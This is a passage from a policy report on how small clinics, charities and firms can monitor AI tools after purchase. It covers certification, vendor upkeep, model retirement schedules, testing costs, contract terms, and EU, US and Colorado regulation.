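That sorting is sensible for most tools but risky for AI scribes. A scribe helps with documentation, so a busy clinic could easily put it in the low-risk group. Yet the next clinician may rely on the note to decide on treatment, and the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues judged that some errors in their drafts could cause serious harm. The clinic would do better to classify the scribe by how its notes are used than by product type.

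### The 2026 certification

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same ideas. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It certifies organisations rather than products, so a certified hospital can still buy a poor tool.

Reports differ on whether a small clinic can apply for the Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a programme for hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, even one that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit.

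The people who wrote the programme did have small clinics in mind. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that his team had first considered prescribing who should sit on an AI governance committee. They dropped the idea after thinking about organisations where the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood. They also considered a clinic in Oklahoma buying an ultrasound machine with AI in it, where requiring seven people with different titles to vet the machine would not have worked. The Joint Commission also asked organisations how much effort the certification would take, and changed it in response.

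Organisations still need some kind of registry of the AI products they use and have to track changes to them, said Ken Grubbs, who runs the accreditation and certification programmes. According to Tonoc Bonilla (2026), a health-care lawyer, they also need a written, organisation-wide AI policy that sets out permitted and prohibited uses, and they have to train their staff. All of these are among the cheap practices. A clinic can write the policy and the registry in a few days, although it has to keep them current.

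Organisations can decide which products need oversight. Walders said he wouldn't put a hospital laundry's AI-equipped washing machines through the governance process, but would probably include a CT scanner. This discretion spares small clinics paperwork about harmless products, but it also means a clinic could exempt an AI scribe because it misjudged the risk.

CHAI published playbooks with suggested controls, tools and examples the week before the certification launched. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centers, contributed. The playbooks could save a clinic from writing its own policy from scratch, but its staff still have to read material on eight topics and decide what applies to them.

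### Does flexibility lower the cost or the standard?

Dropping the committee roles lowers the cost, and it need not lower the standard as long as an assessor still demands evidence that someone did the checking. The first completed certification gives some idea of what that evidence looks like.

Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, became the first certified organisation in August 2026. Its digital chief, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used a tracer, a method from ordinary hospital inspections that involves choosing one case and following it from start to finish. The assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate it, the implementation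 process and the risk rating. Staff were then asked how they used the tool, and whether they followed it too closely or ignored it. One emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more piece of information, like a blood test result.

The five-clinician clinic could pass much of a review like this. It has only one contract, which the manager can easily find. Its risk rating could fit on a page, and interviewing all five clinicians would take a morning. A review of one tool may be easier there than at Hackensack Meridian, where the assessor chose to examine a long, heavily negotiated contract with a major corporate partner.

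The evaluation data would be the difficult part. If the assessor wanted results from the clinic's own patients, a clinician would have to compare drafts with reference answers, which would take just as long even if the assessor were flexible about job titles. Accepting the vendor's test results instead would make the certificate much cheaper but less informative. Neither Walders nor Grubbs explained in the interview how much local testing a small clinic would have to do. The amount required, more than the missing committee, will determine whether small organisations meet the same standard as large ones.

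Combining roles can also weaken the standard because committee members bring different expertise and can disagree with one another. When the manager who chose the scribe also tests it and decides whether to renew the contract, a disappointing result may go unquestioned. The clinic could reduce this problem by having a clinician who wasn't involved in the purchase review the sample, which would require only the reviewer's time.

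The first certification is only weak evidence of whether the programme works for small organisations, because Hackensack Meridian is a large network that had been refining its AI governance for years, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026). Klein said that it already had a culture "deeply rooted in governance". No small clinic seems to have announced a certification since then. But the programme was only two months old in August, and small organisations may need longer to prepare, so the lack of announcements isn't evidence that they can't meet the requirements.

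A second programme, run by the American College of Radiology, may provide a better test. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reported on 2 December that the College will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027. If the pilot includes small independent practices, the College could record how many hours each spends preparing and which requirements it fails. Comparing those records with a large hospital's would show whether small practices do the same checking for less money or do less checking.

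## What should vendors maintain after the sale?

A small clinic can assign someone to monitor its AI scribe and log its errors, but it can't employ an engineer for a single product. The vendor already has engineers, so it could take on more of the upkeep. It can do some of that work better than any customer but lacks the information to do the rest. The evidence here comes mostly from large US health systems and from technology companies' published policies, which apply to customers of any size, and the small organisations in the calculations are invented.

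### What a vendor does better than its customers

A vendor can spread the fixed costs of maintenance across its customers. Idoko and colleagues budgeted CAD 91,728 a year for one engineer to maintain a stroke model at a single hospital. If a vendor needed five such engineers to maintain the model at 50 hospitals, each hospital's share would be about CAD 9,200 a year.

The vendor also controls most of the changes, so it can test a new model or prompt before any customer relies on it and delay the release if the results are bad. It can also pool reports from many clinics. A fault that affects one note in 1,000 occurs about 20 times a year at the five-clinician clinic. A vendor with 200 such clinics would have about 4,000 cases a year, or 11 a day, if the clinics reported them.

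Even large hospitals expect to depend on vendors to monitor AI models. At a health IT summit in July 2026, Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, predicted that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain an AI model that updates on the vendor's schedule, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026). She argued that no health system can monitor all of them, so hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by who will monitor the models for them. UCLA Health has more than 1,000 IT staff, while the typical community health center has about two.

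In October, Dyrda's *‘AI is a living organism’* (2026) covered vendors' accountability after launch with two chief medical information officers, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. The American Medical Association then issued a brief that gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reported on 2 November in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. This division only helps if each party can see and change what it is responsible for.

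### Who can find a fault, and who can fix it

An AI product often passes through four organisations. A developer trains the model, a cloud platform may host it and resell access, an application vendor builds a product around it, and the deployer uses the product.

| Organisation | Faults it can detect | What it can fix | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Faults in its own general tests, or reported by many customers | The model | What the right answer was in a particular case |
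| Cloud platform | Outages, slow responses and failed requests | Hosting | Whether an answer was right |
| Application vendor | Worse results on its test cases, more complaints, more corrections by users | Its prompts and software, and its choice of model | Local facts, and errors that no user corrects |
| Deployer | Errors in its own cases | Its templates, settings, documents and training | Why the tool changed, and whether other customers have the same fault |

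Suppose a new model makes the clinic's scribe leave out secondary diagnoses more often. In the developer's tests, the model writes better summaries on average. The cloud platform registers no failed requests, because every note arrives on time. The vendor will notice only if its test cases include patients with several diagnoses. Otherwise the first person who can detect the fault is a clinician, who can add the missing diagnosis to the note but can't repair the scribe. The vendor could then change its prompt or go back to the old model, if the developer still offers it. Only the developer can change the model, and it may not do so for one product.

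Deployers are responsible for fixing some faults. UW Health's staff caused the fall in diagnosis-code accuracy by changing their own note template, and they repaired it themselves. Even a vendor that had promised to maintain its software perfectly would not have been responsible for that template.

A vendor can also pass work on to its customers. Make, whose customers build automated workflows out of several apps, warned them that Anthropic would retire two models on 15 June 2026. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* explains that customers had to choose a replacement in each affected workflow themselves, or the workflow would fail. A small firm with ten such workflows had to change and recheck all ten.

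### Why the vendor can't do all of it

The main thing a vendor lacks is local reference answers. A scribe vendor may hold the recording, the draft and the clinician's corrections, which is more than most vendors have. But if a clinician signs a note without noticing a missing diagnosis, the vendor's records will show a draft that needed no correction. The vendor of a housing charity's ranking tool knows even less, since it may never learn which families needed help most urgently.

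Results from other customers don't always apply to a new buyer. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical devices. He told a conference in November that medical technology can perform differently depending on factors such as skin colour, so a hospital has to ask whether evidence from one population applies to another. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he advised buyers to find out who else uses a device, whether those settings are comparable, and whose data the developer used to build and test it.

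The vendor also profits from favourable findings, and it can choose where to test, how to measure success and which results to publish. Epic's first sepsis model did worse, on average, in outside evaluations than at the sites Epic reported on. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected too much of the model, though the gap doesn't prove that Epic chose its sites to make the model look better.

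A vendor has a reason to look for faults, since customers leave products that fail. Some of the researchers who reported UW Health's coding problem worked for the scribe's vendor. The incentive is weaker for faults that customers are unlikely to notice. If a vendor finds that its scribe has been leaving diagnoses out of notes for six months, fixing the fault quietly costs less than telling every clinic to recheck its old notes. Schabacker recommends seeking an independent assessment where possible. A cheaper safeguard is for the customer to supply some of the test cases and see the result for each one, not just the average.

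A vendor may also withdraw its product, as Woebot Health did, and the upkeep then ends for every customer at once.

### When a developer retires a model

Developers regularly retire older models, partly to free computing capacity for new ones. Every product built on a retired model has to switch to another, even if the old model worked well.

OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* state minimum notice periods for retiring models, and so do Microsoft and AWS's *Model lifecycle* for models on their cloud platforms. DigitalOcean, another hosting company, normally gives two weeks' notice. Google announces retirements in its Gemini changelog, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the entries for November and December 2026. The table gives recent examples for Google and stated policy for the others, with Microsoft's terms as of May 2026.

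| Company | Notice before retirement | What happens on the day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Google sends requests to a newer model |
| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Microsoft upgrades most standard deployments automatically |
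| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, though it may follow the developer's schedule | Requests fail |

Vendors don't always give the notice their policies set out. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, giving three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it lists no such reason in its schedule. One customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic has kept to its minimum but now rarely exceeds it. Its two announcements in the first half of 2025 gave about six months' notice, while all six since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days.

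Google has made the quickest changes. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced eight weeks later that it was already sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had given no earlier warning in its changelog. On 18 September it promised to keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", and on 2 November it gave that notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

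Vendors can also move retirement dates later. Google had scheduled the end of those two models for 17 June 2026, while the next generation was still in preview, according to the forum post *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*. In April it postponed their retirement on its cloud platform to October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. The delay helped customers who weren't ready, but any small firm that had rushed to finish its tests by June had done so unnecessarily. In another post, *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a user who was about to launch an application after a break in the project had found that its model would be retired in two months.

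What happens on a model's last day affects safety as well as convenience. If requests fail, everybody notices, because the clinic's scribe stops producing drafts and clinicians have to type their notes until the vendor fixes it. If the company substitutes a newer model, the tool keeps working but may behave differently. According to a summary of guidance on switching models (news.baeke.info, 2026), a replacement can make summaries longer and more hedged, or drop data, without causing an error message. Users tend to notice such changes before any automated system does.

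A sudden stop is therefore safer for an organisation that rarely checks its AI and has a good fallback, but worse for a charity whose clients depend on a chatbot at night. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose automatic upgrades when a new default version appears, automatic upgrades only when the old version retires, or no automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement.

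After AWS announces a model's retirement, customers who don't use the model for 15 days may lose access early. This is an extra risk for very small users. For example, a tax-advice charity that runs its own tool and closes for three weeks in summer could reopen to find that the tool no longer works.

### How notice gets lost on the way down

These warnings go to the developer's direct customers. OpenAI emails those who are actively using the model. Anthropic does the same for customers of its own service, but tells those who reach its models through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. The five-clinician clinic is a customer only of its scribe vendor, so it depends on the vendor to pass the warnings on.

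The vendor also uses up part of the notice period. Suppose Anthropic gives 60 days' notice and the vendor spends 40 of those days adapting its prompts to the new model. The clinic can't test the vendor's new version until it exists, so the clinic has at most 20 days for testing, even if the vendor is entirely open with it.

### What 200 test cases cost

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has built an assistant that sorts clients' expenses and drafts replies to their questions. It runs on Gemini 4 Argon. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that from 15 December it would send all requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm keeps a fixed set of 200 past cases with reference answers and wants to recheck them.

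Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Both models cost US$4 per million tokens of input and US$20 per million of output. If each case uses 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one run costs

200 × (3,000 × US$4 + 1,000 × US$20) / 1,000,000 = US$6.40

The firm runs the cases on both models, as OpenAI advises its customers to do, so it can tell new errors from old ones. Staff time costs US$50 an hour, and comparing a new answer with its reference answer takes three minutes.

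| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running 200 cases on two models | Negligible | US$12.80 |
| Reading the notice and migration guide | 2 hours | US$100 |
| Comparing 200 new answers with the reference answers | 10 hours | US$500 |
| Adjusting the prompt and retesting failed cases | 4 hours | US$200 |
| Total | 16 hours | About US$813 |

These figures are invented, except for the token prices. Computing makes up less than 2% of the total, so cheaper models would hardly reduce it. An AI rater that cut the reading by 71%, as the Mayo Clinic's rater would have done for physicians, would lower the total to about US$458, but the firm would first have to find out how often the rater was wrong. Creating the 200 cases, at ten minutes each, would take another 33 hours and cost about US$1,700.

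A firm using one of Anthropic's recent models would pay this bill about once a year, since those models have lasted 12 to 15 months. A firm that kept up with Google's fastest-changing models might pay it several times a year, which would come to about US$2,400 for three changes.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. If the firm's manager can spare three hours a week, the 16 hours of work would take a little over five weeks. The manager would finish about three weeks early with 60 days' notice, but with the 14 days that Google gave, the assistant would run on the new model for about three weeks before the manager finished checking it.

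Two hundred cases are enough to detect a large decline, such as a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, which requires about 150 cases by the formula used for the screening tool. But a new fault that affects one case in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a set of 200.

A vendor can spread the cost of testing across its customers. If the firm had bought the assistant from a company with 500 customers, one test of 200 cases would cost each of them about US$1.63. The vendor would choose those cases, so the firm could add 20 of its own, which would take an hour to check. A fault that affects one in ten of the firm's cases would have an 88% chance of showing up in those 20. For most small organisations, it seems sensible for the vendor to test thoroughly before each change and for the customer to check a few cases that only it can judge.

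The firm should also keep its test cases in a file it controls. OpenAI offered a tool for storing and running such tests, then announced in June 2026 that it would withdraw the tool on 30 November.

### What a contract can settle

A customer can rely on a vendor's upkeep only if the vendor has agreed to do it. The table lists five terms that affect upkeep, with the suggested version of each that would help the clinic most.

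| Term | What it means | A useful version for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disclaimer | The vendor doesn't promise that outputs are correct. | The vendor promises to test each new version and to act if errors exceed an agreed rate. |
| Indemnity | One party agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims. | It covers claims caused by the vendor's own changes. |
| Performance data | The contract sets out which results the customer may see. | The clinic can see test results for each version and export its own drafts and corrections. |
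| Notice of changes | The vendor has to warn the customer. | It covers models, prompts and filters, and the period starts when the clinic can try the new version. |
| Support after termination | The contract says what happens when it ends. | The clinic has time to export its notes and gets written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the recordings. |

An accuracy disclaimer is reasonable, because no vendor can guarantee an error-free AI scribe. A promise about testing is more useful to the clinic, because the vendor can keep it. The scope of an indemnity matters as much as its size, since one that covers only copyright claims won't help a clinic whose scribe recorded the wrong dose.

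The terms at the top of the supply chain favour the supplier. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes a term that lets AWS change or discontinue any model on its Bedrock service at any time "with notice". The quoted term doesn't specify a notice period, and the six months or 45 days come from AWS's separate lifecycle policy. An application vendor that promises its customers stable behaviour may therefore be promising more than its own supplier has promised.

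According to the Digital Medicine Society, most contracting for AI in health care is still bespoke, with each health system setting its own requirements and each vendor responding in its own way. These contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how often small buyers get any of the terms in the table.

Some large buyers tie payment to results. Gale (2025) describes how Jeannine Mages, a vice president at the health system Kaleida Health, pushes for "at-risk" contracts, which let the buyer leave if a product hasn't met expectations after a set period. Otherwise a health system can spend years paying for a tool that doesn't work. But if the vendor measures whether the product met expectations, the contract gives it even more reason to report good results.

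### What a small buyer can demand

Suppose the scribe costs US$100 a month per clinician, so the five-clinician clinic pays the vendor US$6,000 a year. If negotiating special terms cost each side US$4,000 in lawyers' fees, neither would think it worthwhile, and the clinic would accept the standard contract.

The clinic has more power before it signs. In *“AI-Enabled” Without the Hype*, their guidance for rural and community providers, Trujillo and Ochoa-Ruiz (2026) call vendor evaluation the "make-or-break step" and advise a clinic to pause if a vendor can't clearly explain how it validates its tool and monitors it for bias. They also warn rural hospitals about becoming locked in to one vendor, and recommend being able to pause a tool or return to an earlier version. Their organisation, the California Telehealth Resource Center, publishes a checklist of questions for vendors. A clinic can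 ask all of them without a lawyer, but it needs a second vendor to turn to if the answers are poor. It can also get some of the benefit of an at-risk contract by paying monthly.

Buying as a group would give clinics more bargaining power and lower each one's negotiating costs. If 200 such clinics bought together, they would be worth US$1.2 million a year to the vendor. Even if negotiating for the group cost ten times as much as negotiating for one clinic, each clinic's share would be US$200. The group could insist on test results for every version and a proper notice period, which no single clinic could get. It could also hire one person to read those results, which are useless to a clinic where nobody has time to look at them.

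A group would have less influence over the cloud providers and model developers further up the chain. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates for anyone. AWS customers can keep a model for longer by private arrangement with its developer, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep one. Some older models stay available on AWS for a further period at a price the developer sets. The blog Barking Iguana gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as US$6 per million input tokens and US$30 per million output tokens. A large application vendor might pay for extra time, but a small firm with its own tool probably couldn't.

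The group's contract therefore has to allow for the developer's schedule. If it required 90 days' notice of every model change, a vendor that used Anthropic's models would have to plan the switch before Anthropic's 60-day warning arrived. The vendor could do this because Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, usually a year after release.

Standard requests to vendors could help clinics that don't belong to any group. Palmieri and colleagues note that the guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI encourages hospitals to ask vendors for data on bias and for model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A vendor that prepares a model card for a large hospital can send the same one to a five-clinician practice at almost no cost. The vendor would still have to update the card whenever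 the model changed, and the practice would have to check that the card described the version it was using.

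## Whom does the law hold responsible, and does it exempt small organisations?

A small clinic that can't get upkeep terms into its contract has to rely on the duties the law places on its vendor. Those duties mainly cover tools that lawmakers class as risky, and many of the duties haven't taken effect yet. The clinic also has legal duties, a few of which depend on its size. The small organisations in this section are invented. The studies of US regulation cover medical devices, not the tools that charities and small firms typically use.

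The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Duty after launch | Treatment of small deployers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Vendors of high-risk AI monitor it throughout its life. | The duty falls on the vendor. | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI monitor it and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. | No exemption, but lower maximum fines | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
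| US device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries. | Physicians' offices don't have to report. | In force |
| US health discrimination rule | Health organisations look for discrimination in their decision tools. | Regulators expect less of small providers. | Began in May 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Deployers review high-risk tools every year. | Most with fewer than 50 employees escape this duty. | Repealed before it started |
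| Colorado's 2026 law | Deployers give notices and explanations and keep records. | No exemption by size | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A ten-person bookkeeping firm that ranks job applicants with AI is therefore using a high-risk system, while a clinic whose AI scribe only drafts notes probably isn't.

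*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the article doesn't require the vendor to obtain reference answers from each customer, so the vendor could still miss local faults.

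The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers separate duties. The bookkeeping firm would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and have a competent, trained person with enough authority oversee it. If the firm controls the tool's automatic logs, it would have to keep them for at least six months. If it had reason to think the tool posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. The article does not exempt small deployers.

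The work this involves depends heavily on the vendor, because the firm has to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". The instructions might recommend a clear task, such as a monthly test on 50 past applications. But if they only advise staff to watch for unusual results, the firm might comply without ever measuring an error rate.

Firms may also struggle to prove that they did the work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that an organisation chart doesn't demonstrate human oversight. A firm needs a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened. The article describes mid-sized companies that have record-keeping policies but can't show that these cover their AI. Small firms may not have such policies at all.

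### What the simplification package changed

The EU amended the Act before most of these duties began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which, according to National Law Review, include medical devices. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their supervisory bodies in time.

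The package left Article 72's starting date at August 2026. But vendors have little to do under it yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define them start later. The package also gave vendors more freedom over how they monitor. The original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

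Most of the relief for small companies helps those that build AI. The European Union lets small and medium-sized providers use a simplified form for their technical documents. Those with no partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. The package extended this second concession from the very smallest companies to all independent ones with fewer than 250 staff that also meet a financial limit. Small deployers get less relief. The Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to small companies' needs.

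Small deployers also face lower maximum fines. The Act caps the fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The maximum for a bookkeeping firm with a turnover of €1 million is €30,000. A charity gets the lower cap only if it counts as an enterprise, which requires some economic activity, so one that gives all its services away might not qualify.

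Older tools may be exempt from these duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that first sells a ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the duties.

This exception fits badly with how AI tools fail, because drift can make a tool less accurate without any change to its design. An old, unchanged tool may therefore need monitoring more than a new one. The exception also gives vendors a reason to put off redesigning a tool. The package includes no example of a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count.

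### The FDA and medical devices

In the United States, the FDA puts most duties for medical AI on the manufacturer. It lets most AI devices onto the market by "clearing" them as substantially equivalent to an existing device. The manufacturer then has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can inspect manufacturers, order the recall of a dangerous device and order surveillance studies of some higher-risk devices. But it doesn't routinely require a programme to measure a cleared AI device's accuracy in use.

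Hospitals and outpatient treatment centres also have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Physicians' offices are exempt, so the five-clinician clinic would not have to report a death. Its AI scribe probably isn't a medical device anyway, because software that only drafts notes usually falls outside the FDA's definition.

Incident reports, like complaints, miss faults that nobody notices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in the FDA's public database about AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, vague or misleading. The database didn't cover some of the most important risks, such as training data that didn't represent the patients the model would be used on.

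This makes low incident counts hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared in the same way. The AI devices may have been safer, or users may have noticed fewer of their failures.

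The FDA also lets manufacturers avoid some of the cost of updating a device. A significant change normally needs a new submission, which can discourage a company from improving its model. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance, describing the intended changes, how the company will test them and their possible effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

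For example, a manufacturer could get advance approval to retrain a stroke model on scans from new machines if the model's sensitivity stayed above a set level. The regulator would do some of its work before the change, which could get corrections to hospitals sooner. Each hospital would still receive a changed tool, though, and the manufacturer's average result might hide a decline on one hospital's scanners.

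### Where the 9% figure comes from

A 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined 692 devices approved from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the approvals, or about 62, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". Dolin and colleagues repeat a looser version of this finding, that only 9% of AI health tools have a surveillance plan.

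A manufacturer's surveillance plan might not include a prospective study. It might instead involve tracking complaints, rerunning a fixed set of test cases and asking hospitals for error reports. The 9% therefore doesn't show that the other 91% of devices had no surveillance plan. The figure also concerns manufacturers, so it can't be used to estimate how many hospitals monitor their tools.

The review looked for gaps in what the approvals reported, and a manufacturer may do work that doesn't appear there. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes another research team's warning that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency also receives information that clinicians can't read. The figure could also overstate monitoring, if some of the 62 manufacturers never finished their studies. It is reasonable evidence that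 buyers can rarely find a prospective post-market study in a device's approval, but weak evidence of how much monitoring takes place.

### Federal rules on clinical decision tools

Two federal rules from 2024 cover some clinical tools that aren't medical devices. One implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health organisations that receive federal money. Since May 2025 these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A federal court struck down the rule's protections for gender identity in October 2025 but left the duty on decision tools in place.

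The rule does not exempt small clinics. But when the health department issued the rule, it said it might consider an organisation's size and resources when judging what was reasonable, and would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small provider. A clinic could perhaps meet that standard by asking its vendor which traits a tool uses and keeping a record of the answer. The duty concerns discrimination, so a clinic might not breach it by using a tool that had become equally inaccurate for everybody.

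The other rule, on transparency, has required developers of federally certified health record software since January 2025 to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer tested them for validity and fairness and how often it will update and retest them. This should help small clinics most, because they can't easily investigate a tool themselves. But in December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider plan to cut regulation. A clinic would therefore be wise to ask for the same information in its contract.

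### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

Colorado passed the clearest exemption by size, but it never took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and review each system at least once a year. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees would have been exempt from the programme, the assessments and the yearly review if they used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer had supplied. They would still have had to take reasonable care and notify people about the system.

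Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations, and lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). As of May, the new law was due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

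The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no exemption based on size. It dropped the yearly review for everyone, so small organisations don't need an exemption from monitoring. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public services.

Suppose a letting agency with eight employees uses AI to rank rental applications. It will have to tell applicants about the AI beforehand and, if the AI influences a refusal, explain the AI's role within 30 days. It will also have to let applicants correct wrong data, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. It won't have to check whether the rankings are still accurate. Appeals may reveal some wrong refusals, but only those that applicants challenge.

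The law does more about unannounced updates. Developers must notify each deployer directly, within a reasonable time, of any change likely to affect a covered tool's results, and must supply instructions for monitoring it. A public changelog alone is not enough. The notice can come after the change, so the letting agency might still use a new version for several weeks before learning about it.

Most health care is exempt from these duties, and the five-clinician clinic gets the same exemption as the state's largest hospital. Health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, have to follow the duties only for employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, and explain AI's role if they use it to decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices under FDA oversight are also exempt.

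Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to US$20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department US$46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

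### Should duties follow size or risk?

The case for exempting small organisations rests on fixed costs. If monitoring a tool takes 150 hours a year at US$50 an hour, the cost is about 1.9% of a US$400,000 payroll but only 0.04% of a US$20 million payroll. Most community health centers in Hurlbert and Flowers's survey said they lacked the resources to evaluate predictive models, and a legal duty to do so wouldn't give them a data scientist. Some would stop using AI, and their patients would lose any benefit from it. Others might write a monitoring policy that nobody followed, which could be worse than admitting that nobody was checking.

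But exempting small organisations removes the duty where checking is already weakest, as it is at independent hospitals. A tenant rejected because of a faulty ranking loses the home whether the landlord's agent has eight employees or 800. An exemption could also weaken small customers' bargaining position, because a vendor has more reason to prepare test results for a customer who needs them to comply with the law.

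The number of employees is also a poor guide to how many people a tool can harm. Suppose the eight-person letting agency screens 6,000 applications a year, while a manufacturer with 400 employees uses a similar tool on 600 job applicants. If an update makes both tools wrongly reject an extra 2% of applicants, the agency turns away 120 more people and the manufacturer 12. Colorado's old exemption would have excused the agency, but not the manufacturer, from the yearly review.

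Basing duties on how risky a use is avoids this problem, but it depends on lawmakers classifying uses correctly. That can go wrong, as with AI scribes. Their errors can affect a patient's treatment, but they probably don't count as high-risk in the EU or as medical devices in the United States, and Colorado's law excludes tools that only draft or summarise information for a person to review.

A better approach would base the existence of a duty on risk, and adjust the paperwork, fines and available help for size. The EU does roughly this, and the US discrimination rule does it more loosely. For the letting agency, the law could require a yearly check of 50 past decisions using a test kit from the vendor, which might take a day. A company with 400 employees could reasonably do more. The check would cost the agency far less than writing its own monitoring programme.

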